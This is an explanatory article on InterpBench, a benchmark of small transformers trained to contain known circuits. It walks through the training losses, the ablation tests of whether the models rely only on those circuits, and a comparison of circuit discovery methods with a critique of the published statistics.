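# InterpBench: testing circuit discovery on transformers trained to contain known circuits

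## What InterpBench is and how its models are trained

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers with known inner workings. Researchers use it to test methods for finding out how a neural network computes its answers. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built it by choosing in advance which parts of each model should perform the computation, then training the model to use those parts. They published it in the NeurIPS 2024 datasets and benchmarks track.

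A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. Every head and MLP reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Many of these components may do nothing useful for a given task. The task's circuit consists of the components that carry it out and the connections between them. In InterpBench's circuits, each node is one attention head or one MLP, and each edge is a connection between two nodes.

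Finding circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks. Researchers first found circuits by hand and later wrote programs to search for them. It is hard to tell whether a circuit found either way is right. The usual check is to change the activations (the numbers that nodes output) and see whether the circuit correctly predicts what happens. But there are several competing versions of this check, and they give different results. Automatic methods make the problem worse because they often search for the subgraph that scores best on such a check, so a high score shows that the search went well but doesn't establish that it found the circuit the model uses.

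The other option is to compare a method's output with a circuit that people worked out by hand. The most popular choice is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task is to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Wang and colleagues traced the model's behaviour on this task to 26 attention heads. Gupta and colleagues tested that circuit on 10,000 sentences and found that some nodes outside it affected the output more than some nodes inside it. Interfering with the first layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the output 99.9% of the time. The circuit usually used for scoring leaves out that MLP, so a method that includes it gets a lower score, even though including it may well be correct.

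### Tracr and its limits as a test

One solution is to build a model whose circuit is known from the start. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. For example, the task frac_prevs is to compute, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, x, x the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A RASP program can mark each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not, then average the marks over the positions up to the current one. An MLP can do the marking and an attention head the averaging, so anyone can read the compiled model's circuit off the program.

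The weights of a Tracr model are very different from those of a trained network. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and the task uses only a small share of the activations. Tracr models also lack superposition, in which a model packs several features into the same few dimensions, and which researchers believe is common in real models. A discovery method could do well on a Tracr model just by finding the parts that are not zero, but this would fail on any model trained by gradient descent. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the components that were entirely zero remain in the compressed model.

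InterpBench uses the circuit from a Tracr-compiled model but not its weights. The compiled model serves as the high-level model, which defines the desired algorithm. A new transformer, the low-level model, is trained by gradient descent to implement that algorithm. Its weights end up much closer to those of a naturally trained model than the Tracr weights are.

### Interchange interventions and other ablations

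The training rests on an operation called the interchange intervention, also known as resample ablation. It needs two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Run the model on $s$ and save the activation of some node $V$. Then run it on $b$, but when the computation reaches $V$, put in the saved value. Everything after $V$ proceeds as normal. The output of this mixed run is

$$\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$$

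where $M$ is the model. The same definition covers swapping several nodes at once. If two models follow the same algorithm, then making the same swap at matching places in both should give the same output, even when that output is wrong for $b$.

Two cruder operations need no second input. Mean ablation replaces the node's activation with its average over the data, and zero ablation replaces it with zero. If a node outputs the same value for every input, interchange interventions and mean ablation have no effect on it, even if the rest of the model depends on that value. Zero ablation can reveal this dependence because it removes the value. InterpBench's training uses only interchange interventions, so the other two operations can serve as independent checks afterwards.

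### The three losses

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns the matching-swap idea into a training objective. It starts with an alignment $\Pi$, a map that assigns to each node $V^H$ of the high-level model $M^H$ a set of nodes $\Pi(V^H)$ in the low-level model $M^L$. The loss compares the two models under matching swaps:

$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

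Here Loss is cross-entropy for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and mean squared error for tasks whose answer is a number.

IIT only ever swaps nodes inside the planted circuit. The low-level model usually has spare heads and MLPs that correspond to nothing in the high-level model, and IIT leaves them free to take part in the computation. Strict IIT (SIIT), the addition of Gupta and colleagues, swaps those as well. If $V^L$ is a node outside the circuit and $y_b$ is the right answer for the base input, the strictness loss is

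$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

So the model should still give the right answer for $b$ when an outside node carries information about $s$. The behaviour loss is ordinary supervised training, with no swap at all:

$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ M^L(b)\big)$$

In the original algorithm, each round of training goes like this:

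1. Draw base and source inputs from the training data.
2. Pick a high-level node at random and look up the low-level nodes aligned with it. Make the swap in both models, compare the outputs, multiply the loss by its weight, and update the low-level model. The high-level model never changes.
3. Pick one low-level node outside the circuit. Swap it, compare the output with the right answer for the base input, weight the loss, and update again.
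4. Run the low-level model on the base input without any swap, compare with the right answer, weight the loss, and update a third time.

Training repeats this until the model converges or the budget runs out. Two percentages measure progress. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on circuit nodes after which the low-level model gives the same output as the high-level model. Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) is the share of swaps on nodes outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged.

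The loss weights need some tuning. For the main models, Gupta and colleagues fixed the IIT and behaviour weights at 1 and chose a strictness weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In a sweep over four tasks, a strictness weight of about 0.5 worked best on average. Lower values reduced SIIA, and higher values reduced IIA. Results also varied with the random seed, slightly on some tasks and a lot on others.

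### A worked example

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap in IIT with a high-level model that computes $3x+2$ and a low-level model with three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. One way to fill in the numbers is to let the low-level output be $a+b+c$, where the circuit node computes $a=3x+2$ and the two outside nodes compute $b=x$ and $c=-x$. The outside nodes cancel, so the model is right on every input. The three nodes hold 5, 1 and −1 on a base input of 1, and 14, 4 and −4 on a source input of 4.

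| Nodes swapped | Low-level output | Desired output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 | 0 |
| $a$ | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 | 0 |
| $b$ | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 | 9 |
| $c$ | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | 5 | 9 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 5 + 4 − 4 = 5 | 5 | 0 |

The behaviour loss covers the row with no swap, and the IIT loss covers the swap of $a$. Both losses are zero, so training with IIT alone would not change the model, even though two nodes outside the circuit pass $x$ into the output. Only the strictness loss penalises this, because it swaps $b$ or $c$ alone.

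Swapping $b$ and $c$ together hides the fault again, because taking every outside node from the source run and $a$ from the base run is the same as running the model on the source and swapping in $a$ from the base. IIT already trains the model to get that swap right.

By design, the strictness loss allows nodes outside the circuit to contribute a constant to the output. Suppose the nodes are instead $a=3x-5$, $b=7$ and $c=0$. The output is still $3x+2$, swapping $a$ still gives 14, and swapping $b$ changes nothing because $b$ is 7 for every input. All three losses are zero, but setting $b$ to zero lowers the output for the base input from 5 to −2. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that outside nodes can contribute a constant, and note that training holds those nodes constant on the kind of input the task supplies, but not necessarily on others.

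### The collection

By the published count, InterpBench has 16 main Tracr tasks, 69 Tracr tasks added later, and one IOI model. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main tasks in their evaluation. They generated the RASP programs for 26 of the Tracr tasks by prompting GPT-4 with a few examples. The other 59 came from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs by Thurnherr and Scheurer. The main tasks include detecting spam keywords, removing consecutive duplicates and classifying tokens by how often they occur. Many of the later tasks apply a function, such as a square or a cosine, to every number in a list.

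That count is slightly off. Task 19, removing consecutive duplicates, appears among both the main tasks and the later ones, so there are 84 distinct RASP tasks. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), who built a test of AI agents on top of InterpBench in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, also count 84 RASP-derived models and set aside two IOI tasks. A file listing of the model repository, cybershiptrooper's *InterpBench* (the user name is Gupta's), has separate folders for "ioi" and "ioi_next_token", which supports their count of two IOI tasks. The total of 86 is still correct, but it consists of 84 RASP tasks and two IOI tasks.

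The 84 RASP-derived circuits are small, with one to ten components each and an average of 1.94. Khan and colleagues count 163 components in total, of which 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention heads.

Tracr's compiled models usually have one or two attention heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues gave the trained transformers up to four, so that some heads could stay outside the circuit, and halved the width of each head. They matched each MLP in the Tracr model to the MLP in the same layer of the trained model, and each Tracr head to a randomly chosen head in that layer. According to the dataset card that Khan and colleagues posted on Hugging Face, the first layer's MLP in the frac_prevs model marks the "x" tokens, and one of the second layer's four heads averages the marks. The other seven heads and the second MLP are outside the circuit.

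These networks are tiny. According to the metadata in iarcuschin's *Add new models*, an update to the repository when it held 83 models, the frac_prevs model has 3,456 weights, not counting embeddings. Many of the later models have only 384, with four heads of dimension 1. The largest RASP-derived model, which scales a sequence by its maximum, has 1.44 million.

The IOI models show that the planted circuit need not come from RASP. Gupta and colleagues wrote a simplified, three-step version of Wang and colleagues' circuit. One head detects a repeated name, a second passes that information on, and a third raises the score of every name except the repeated one. The low-level model has six layers with four heads each. Each step maps to a whole layer instead of a single head, so the ground truth is coarser than in the Tracr models. Training applies the IIT and strictness losses only to the last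 token, with ten times the usual weight, and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest of the sentence.

The team trained the main models until both IIA and SIIA reached 100% on the validation data. Each run usually took one to eight hours on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. The paper and the metadata differ on some training settings, so it helps to check both when reproducing the models. Gupta and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.001 throughout, but Arcuschin's update lists 0.01 for at least eight of the 16 main models. It also lists the later models' settings for task 8, which just copies its input, so the repository's copy of that model is probably not the one the team evaluated.

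### Changes for the later models

For the 69 later tasks, the team used a revised training method from Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024). Anders and Garriga-Alonso were trying to plant several overlapping circuits in one model and found parts of the original method unsatisfactory.

Their first complaint was about the three updates per round. Each update follows the slope of a different loss, so the model is never descending a single landscape. Gupta and colleagues had tried a single update on the summed loss

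$$L = L_{\text{IIT}} + L_{\text{strict}} + L_{\text{behaviour}}$$

and found that it worked worse. Anders got the same result with the default settings of Adam, the optimiser, and suspected its memory. Adam scales each step by a running average of past squared gradients, and a parameter called $\beta_2$ controls how far back that average reaches. At the default of 0.999 it covers roughly the last thousand steps. At 0.9 it covers about ten. With $\beta_2$ at 0.9 the summed loss converged, and the later InterpBench models use it. Their learning rate also falls steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002 over the course of training.

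The other main change is to the strictness loss, which originally swapped one outside node at a time. Anders worried that this would fail to penalise backup behaviour, where one component takes over when another fails. For example, two spare heads could duplicate the work of the circuit's head, and a later MLP could compare the three outputs and discard any that differed from the other two. Swapping either spare head alone would then change nothing, so the loss would not penalise either of them. The new version swaps each outside node with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, so it sometimes swaps both spare heads at once.

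Anders offers this as speculation, and the example has a flaw. An MLP that always sided with the majority would also overrule the circuit's own head when IIT swapped it, which would raise the IIT loss. Subtler kinds of backup could still go undetected, and random subsets have another advantage in larger models. A random subset contains exactly one of the cancelling nodes $b$ and $c$ half the time, however many other nodes there are. Picking one node at a time selects $b$ or $c$ on every draw when they are the only nodes outside the circuit, but on only a quarter of draws when there are eight, as in the frac_prevs model.

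The later models also meet a slightly looser standard. According to their metadata, training stopped at 99.9% instead of 100%, and the lowest final SIIA that Gupta and colleagues report among them is 99.623%, for a task that counts how often each token occurs. However, Anders changed the IIA measurement used in training, which had tested one circuit node per validation batch, to test every circuit node and average the results. The main models' perfect scores therefore came from a less thorough check.

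## Ablation tests of whether the models use their planted circuits

A planted circuit can serve as ground truth only if the trained model uses it. Swapping activations at circuit nodes must change the output as the high-level model predicts, and nodes outside the circuit must not affect the output. Gupta and colleagues trained the main models until IIA reached 100%, so they treat the first condition as settled, and their ablation tests mostly concern the second.

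### Swapping one node at a time

The main measure is the node effect, the share of interchange interventions on a node that make the model's answer wrong. For a node $V$, a source input $s$ and a base input $b$ with right answer $y_b$,

$$\text{effect}_V(b, s) = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V) \neq y_b\big]$$

which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Averaging over many pairs of inputs gives a score between 0 and 1. Two of the 16 main tasks are regression tasks, meaning that the answer is a number. For these, an answer counts as changed if it moves by 0.05 or more.

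To see what the strictness loss adds, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of models on the same tasks without it, using plain IIT. Several nodes outside the planted circuits had large effects in the IIT models, but almost all of these effects disappeared in the SIIT models. The largest that remained were 0.09 in task 3 (frac_prevs) and 0.04 in task 21, which extracts the unique tokens from a sequence. In 12 of the 16 tasks, every outside node's effect in the SIIT model rounds to zero. The 0.09 is a little surprising in a model trained to 100% SIIA, but the team measured node effects on test data and SIIA on validation data.

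Circuit nodes usually had very large effects. In 11 tasks, swapping any of them changed the output every time. But in Task 8, which copies its input, at least one node in the planted circuit had no effect. A discovery method that correctly left this node out would be scored as having made an error.

The IOI model also did well on this test. Its circuit nodes had effects between 0.48 and 1, and no node outside the circuit had an effect above 0.001. In GPT-2 small, the heads in the IOI circuit found by hand had an average effect of only 0.028, compared with 0.009 for the other nodes tested.

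Node effect misses changes that leave the answer the same. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured how far a swap shifts the model's probabilities. Write $D(o)$ for the KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) between an output $o$ and the right answer for the base input. The normalised score is

$$\frac{D(\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)) - D(M(b))}{D(M(s)) - D(M(b))}$$

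The score is 0 if the swap does no harm and 1 if it does as much harm as running the whole model on the source input. On five randomly chosen tasks, the score separated nodes in the circuit from nodes outside it in the SIIT models but not in the IIT models.

On a later web page about the project, Gupta points out that the gap in IIT also undermines Geiger and colleagues' claim that an IIT loss of zero makes the high-level model a "constructive abstraction" of the network. This formal notion, from Beckers and Halpern, also covers interventions on nodes outside the circuit. The team also considered blocking gradients outside the circuit or freezing the weights there, but neither worked as well as the strictness loss. Gupta guesses that the residual streams were so small that untrained nodes outside the circuit added noise to the dimensions carrying the signal.

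### Mean and zero ablation

Gupta and colleagues repeated the single-node tests with mean and zero ablation, which the training never used.

In all 16 tasks, the largest effect of any node outside the circuit is the same under mean ablation as under interchange, to two decimal places. This agreement is only mild support, because neither test can detect a node whose output is constant.

With zero ablation, by contrast, half of the tasks have at least one node outside the planted circuit that changes some outputs when zeroed. The effects are largest in task 4, which computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. Its outside nodes have a median effect of 0.75, and zeroing at least one of them changes the output every time. In task 3, one outside head has an effect of 0.43. In the other six affected tasks, the largest effects are between 0.01 and 0.11.

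Gupta and colleagues suggest two explanations for this: the planted circuits may not be entirely true, or zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers believe. The two are related, because zeroing a node outside the circuit removes any constant it contributes, and the strictness loss permits such constants. Whether that node belongs to the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to account for. Under interchange, it has to account for why different inputs give different outputs, whereas under zero ablation it has to produce the right output without any contribution from other nodes.

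Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) make this point more generally in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They found that circuit scores are very sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how the ablation is done, and concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation. For this reason, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) built the software in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* to report several checks instead of one.

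Nearly constant outputs probably explain part of the result. Gupta and colleagues found that most outside nodes with a high zero-ablation effect have small outputs that vary little. Their examples are less clear, because the spread in each node's norm (the overall size of its output) is more than a third of the average, which doesn't look much like a constant. The task 3 head has an average norm of 1.51, with a spread of 0.55. The last MLP in task 11, which they say needs further study, has an effect of 0.11 and a normalised norm of 1.33, also with a spread of 0.55.

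Task 20, which detects spam keywords, shows why zero ablation is hard to interpret. Zeroing a circuit node never changes the output, but zeroing one of the nodes outside the circuit changes 10% of outputs, so anyone relying on this test alone would pick the wrong nodes. The result also raises a doubt about the circuit, because a node fixed at zero carries no information about the input. The right answer must have reached the output some other way, perhaps straight from the input through the residual stream.

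### Ablating everything outside the circuit

A harder test is to ablate all the nodes outside the planted circuit at once. If the model relies only on that circuit, it should still get nearly everything right. The table shows the results alongside those of the single-node tests.

| Task | Largest effect of one outside node, swapped or mean-ablated | Largest effect of one outside node, zeroed | Accuracy with all outside nodes mean-ablated | Accuracy with all outside nodes zeroed |
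|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: fraction of "x" so far | 0.09 | 0.428 | 0.0 | 0.131 |
| 4: opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.248 |
| 8: copy the input | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| 11: count words by length | 0.00 | 0.113 | 0.967 | 0.887 |
| 13: trend of a number sequence | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.959 | 0.943 |
| 18: classify tokens by frequency | 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.949 | 0.913 |
| 19: remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.067 | 0.829 | 0.527 |
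| 20: detect spam keywords | 0.00 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| 21: extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.107 | 0.889 | 0.544 |
| 26: repeat tokens in a cascade | 0.00 | 0.013 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 29: abbreviate tokens | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| 33: odd or even word length | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| 34: ratio of vowels to consonants | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.805 | 0.784 |
| 35: alternate capitals | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.915 | 0.989 |
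| 36: classify emoji by mood | 0.00 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 37: reverse words | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.837 | 0.548 |

Only tasks 20 and 36 keep perfect accuracy under joint mean ablation. Accuracy falls to zero on task 3 and by more than a third on tasks 4, 8 and 26. The single-node tests did little to predict these losses. In task 37, no node outside the circuit has a measurable effect on its own under any of the three ablations, yet zeroing all of them at once cuts accuracy to 55%.

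Gupta and colleagues give two explanations. One is the strict tolerance on regression tasks, where an answer more than 0.05 away from the original counts as wrong. When they loosened the tolerance for task 3, accuracy under joint mean ablation rose to 28.9% at a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5.

But the answers in task 3 are fractions between 0 and 1, so a tolerance of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole range, and even a model that ignored its input could do well. The settings in iarcuschin's *Update metadata files* give the task four letters (a, b, c and x) and a maximum length of five tokens. If the letters are equally common and an error of exactly 0.25 passes, always answering 0.25 would be acceptable 75% of the time at the first letter, 94% at the second, 84% at the third and 95% at the fourth. That averages 87%, slightly better than the ablated model, so the 84.1% is not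 evidence that the circuit can compute the fraction by itself. The score of zero doesn't prove that it can't, since a circuit that computed the fraction but shifted every answer by 0.15 would also fail the strict test. Tolerance can't explain the losses in tasks 8, 26 and 29, because their answers come from a fixed set.

The other explanation is that ablating many nodes at once pushes the model's activations outside their normal range, which Gupta and colleagues expect would also cause trouble in realistic models. This is a fair concern, but the result would still count against the circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which also uses mean ablation to check circuits, answers the same concern by arguing that unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes. The planted circuits in InterpBench aren't supposed to depend on those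 nodes.

If the outside nodes were constant on the task's inputs, as the strictness loss is meant to ensure, mean ablation would leave their values unchanged and accuracy would not fall. The drop therefore suggests that some outside nodes vary with the input and that the output depends on them jointly. A node that varies only with position is a possible exception, if the average was taken over positions too. In tasks 3, 29 and 35, zeroing the outside nodes did less damage than setting them to their averages, although Gupta and colleagues describe zero ablation as the more aggressive operation. This also counts against the explanation that accuracy fell because ablation pushed activations outside their normal range.

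These results affect how far the planted circuits can be trusted as answer keys. In task 3, a discovery method that ablates many nodes together could justifiably keep some nodes outside the planted circuit, and it would score lower on the benchmark as a result. Gupta and colleagues raised much the same objection to using the hand-found IOI circuit this way.

### Why the training allows joint effects

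The main models' strictness loss swaps only one outside node at a time, so it doesn't rule out two kinds of joint effects. The simpler is an accumulation of small errors. The frac_prevs model has eight nodes outside its circuit. If ablating each one moved the answer by 0.04 in the same direction, every node would pass the 0.05 test alone, but ablating all eight together would move the answer by 0.32. That would fit the results for task 3, where most errors were between 0.1 and 0.5.

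The other kind is interaction, where changing one node alters the effect of changing another. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define this for pairs of edges, and the same definition works for nodes. If $\delta_V$ and $\delta_W$ are the effects of changing $V$ and $W$ separately, and $\delta_{VW}$ is the effect of changing both, their interaction is

$$I(V, W) = \delta_{VW} - \delta_V - \delta_W$$

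The original strictness loss pushes $\delta_V$ and $\delta_W$ towards zero but does not directly penalise $I$. If both single effects are zero, the joint effect equals the interaction, which can be large. The backup behaviour that Anders worried about would be an example.

Tan and colleagues also work out what the interaction depends on when two edges feed the same component. For small changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to the component's input, it is approximately

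$$\Delta_1^\top Q\, \Delta_2$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task's score with respect to that input. If everything after that point were linear, including the score, $Q$ would be zero and the effects would simply add up. Transformers are not linear, so two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together.

Testing every combination of outside nodes quickly becomes impractical, because eight nodes have 255 non-empty subsets and each further node roughly doubles the number. Gupta lists this exponential growth among the reasons the approach doesn't scale. The 69 later models should be less exposed to the problem, because their training swapped random halves of the outside nodes.

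There is little direct evidence on whether they are. Gupta and colleagues report accuracy, IIA and SIIA for these models, but no joint ablation. The near-perfect SIIA scores would be good evidence against joint effects under interchange if the team computed them on random subsets, as in the new loss, but the definition of SIIA doesn't specify this. A simple check would be to run the joint ablation on task 39, a version of frac_prevs with longer sequences and the revised training, and compare the result with that for task 3.

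### Checks by other researchers

In a footnote to the 2024 post on polysemantic benchmarks, Anders commented on the models that were public at the time (17, by the post's count). According to Anders, some of the tasks did not work as intended, and some were pure memorisation. Anders considered tasks 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust.

This list doesn't match the joint ablation results well. Under mean ablation, tasks 18, 19 and 21 have respectable scores of 0.949, 0.829 and 0.889, but tasks 3 and 4 have the two lowest scores of the 16. Anders gives no criteria, and the footnote is about tasks, so it may reflect whether a task requires real computation more than whether its circuit is isolated.

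The metadata supports that interpretation. According to iarcuschin, the models for tasks 33 to 37 have only 384 weights each and vocabularies of at most ten tokens. Task 36, one of the two tasks with perfect joint scores, sorts three emoji into three classes. A model can solve it by storing one answer per emoji, so the perfect score is weak evidence that SIIT can isolate a more complicated circuit. Anders also left open whether IIT and SIIT do what their designers want, and what test would show that unused nodes contribute nothing meaningful.

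Tan and colleagues needed more models than InterpBench provides, so they applied its SIIT procedure to 30 candidate programs from TracrBench. They then reloaded each trained model from its saved weights and checked whether it reproduced the program's behaviour on held-out inputs. Eight models passed and 21 failed. The remaining program did not compile within the time limit.

This suggests that SIIT doesn't work reliably on a new task without further effort, which fits with Gupta and colleagues having to tune it task by task. Different settings might have worked for some of the 21. The candidates may also have been harder than average, because InterpBench had already taken 59 programs from the same collection.

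Gupta and colleagues released the published models after they had reached nearly perfect accuracy, so these failures are not evidence against them. The check also tested only whether the models could do the task. Twenty-one could not, and the eight that passed could still be using nodes outside their planted circuits. Tan and colleagues did exclude one published model as "defective", without naming it. They left out another 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight models they kept.

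Errors in the planted circuits can carry over to later work that builds on them. Khan and colleagues labelled each circuit component's role by tracing it back to the RASP program through InterpBench's alignment map, so their labels describe what each component was trained to do. If a model also relies on nodes outside the circuit, an AI agent could explain every labelled component correctly and still miss part of how the model works.

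## How circuit discovery methods score on the planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five circuit discovery methods. Each method returns a set of edges, and its score depends on how well those edges match the planted circuit, whether or not the model relies on that circuit alone.

### How each method chooses edges

ACDC tests edges one at a time, starting at the output and working back towards the input. For each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge. It then tests the next edge on what is left of the model. This is slow because every edge needs its own run. The result for one edge can also depend on which edges ACDC has already removed.

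Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. Its score for an edge $e$ is

$$\text{score}(e) = \Delta m_e^\top \nabla L$$

where $\Delta m_e$ is the difference between the corrupted and clean signals along the edge, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the error $L$ with respect to the input that the edge feeds. EAP takes this gradient on the clean run only, so the estimate can be far off if the error curves sharply between the two signals.

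For example, let the error be $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the model's margin in favour of the right answer, and suppose that corrupting an edge moves $z$ from 10 to −10. The error rises by 10, but EAP predicts a rise of only 0.0009 because the curve is almost flat at $z=10$. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between clean and corrupted. Ten evenly spaced points, the number Gupta and colleagues used, would give the correct rise here.

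Subnetwork probing (SP) finds a circuit by training masks. Node SP gives each node a mask value that controls whether it stays in the circuit, then adjusts these values by gradient descent. The loss is lower when the masks preserve the model's behaviour and keep fewer nodes. Edge SP does the same with one mask per edge.

The methods also used different error measures. ACDC and both versions of SP used KL divergence for classification tasks and $L_2$ distance for regression tasks, while EAP and EAP-IG used cross-entropy and mean absolute error. This difference could explain part of any gap between the two groups' scores.

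### Edge AUROC

Each method has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps. This is a threshold for ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, and the strength of the sparsity penalty for SP. Gupta and colleagues varied the setting and recorded the share of planted edges and the share of all other edges that the method kept at each value. Plotting the first share against the second gives the ROC curve, and edge AUROC is the area under it. For a method that scores every edge, this area equals the chance that a random planted edge ranks above a random edge from outside the circuit, with ties counting as half.

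All five methods treat the query, key and value inputs of an attention head as separate nodes. Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. But SIIT constrains only the head as a whole, so a trained model could implement the head's role through any of these inputs. Gupta and colleagues therefore merged the inputs before scoring. If a method's circuit or the planted circuit includes any of a head's inputs, the whole head counts as part of that circuit. Based on its architecture, the frac_prevs model has 110 edges with separate inputs and 54 after merging.

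The scores are coarse because the circuits are so small. Nine of the 16 planted circuits have only two edges, according to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026). If two of 54 edges belong to the circuit, there are 104 ways to pair a circuit edge with an edge outside it, and each pair ranked in the wrong order lowers the score by about 0.01.

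Node SP selects nodes instead of edges, so its results need a further conversion. Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found if node SP kept both nodes it connects, which they acknowledge is a simplification. This can add wrong edges even when node SP finds exactly the right nodes. For example, if a circuit runs from the input to an MLP and from there to the output, the conversion also adds an edge directly from the input to the output.

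### The 2024 ranking

ACDC had the highest median score. An earlier version of the paper by Tan and colleagues lists the medians behind the published plots: 0.959 for ACDC, 0.910 for EAP-IG, 0.884 for edge SP, 0.852 for node SP and 0 for EAP. ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP each scored 1 on at least one model, while node SP's best score was 0.971. The conversion from nodes to edges may partly explain node SP's lower maximum.

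Gupta and colleagues compared each pair of methods using a significance test and an effect size, Vargha and Delaney's $\hat{A}_{12}$. The effect size is the chance that a random score from the first method is higher than a random score from the second, so 0.5 means no difference. The last column of the table is calculated from these effect sizes, as explained below, and is not in their paper.

| Comparison | Published p-value | $\hat{A}_{12}$ | p-value that an unpaired U-test would give |
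|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC and node SP | 0.000427 | 0.742 | 0.02 |
| ACDC and edge SP | 0.028417 | 0.541 | 0.7 |
| ACDC and EAP | 0.000061 | 0.910 | below 0.001 |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.099481 | 0.555 | 0.6 |
| Node SP and edge SP | 0.015503 | 0.355 | 0.16 |
| Node SP and EAP | 0.000153 | 0.844 | below 0.001 |
| Node SP and EAP-IG | 0.000979 | 0.316 | 0.08 |
| Edge SP and EAP | 0.000031 | 0.887 | below 0.001 |
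| Edge SP and EAP-IG | 0.307821 | 0.486 | 0.9 |
| EAP and EAP-IG | 0.000648 | 0.111 | below 0.001 |

From these figures, Gupta and colleagues concluded that ACDC is better than EAP and both versions of SP, and that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC. Some individual tasks were exceptions. On task 33, which checks whether words have an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat ACDC. The team left the reason to future work.

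The ranking differs from earlier results. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023 and compared it with SP on a few tasks. According to Gupta and colleagues, SP did about as well. Later that year, Syed, Rager and Conmy ranked EAP above ACDC in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Both papers used fewer tasks than InterpBench and relied mainly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, so InterpBench's results deserve more weight if the statistics are sound.

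### Checking the statistics

Gupta and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, an unpaired test that pools the 32 scores of two methods and ignores which model each score came from. But their p-values suggest that they used Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, a paired test that compares the two methods model by model. This inference rests on calculations that are not in their paper, but anyone can repeat them from the published figures.

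Comparing two methods on 16 models gives 16 differences. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, so all $2^{16}$ = 65,536 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The lowest two-sided p-value the signed-rank test can produce is therefore 2/65,536, or 0.000031, and the next lowest is 4/65,536, or 0.000061. These are the published values for edge SP against EAP and for ACDC against EAP. Three more of the ten published values (0.000153, 0.000427 and 0.015503) are exact results of this test. The other five are not, perhaps because two methods tied on some models and the software switched to an approximation.

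The effect sizes support the same conclusion. $\hat{A}_{12}$ is the U-test statistic divided by the number of possible pairs of scores, 256 here, so it largely determines the U-test's p-value. For ACDC against edge SP, that p-value would be about 0.7, far from the published 0.028.

The paired test is the better choice because all five methods ran on the same models, so this is probably just a mistake in naming. Under that test, ACDC's lead over node SP and EAP is solid, but its lead over edge SP is much weaker. The effect size against edge SP is 0.541, and the paper's own band for a "small" effect starts at 0.56. The p-value of 0.028 is also above 0.005, the threshold after a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, although it would pass the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that ACDC is "substantially better" than edge SP is too strong. Edge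 SP is also the fairer comparison, since the conversion to edges puts node SP at a disadvantage.

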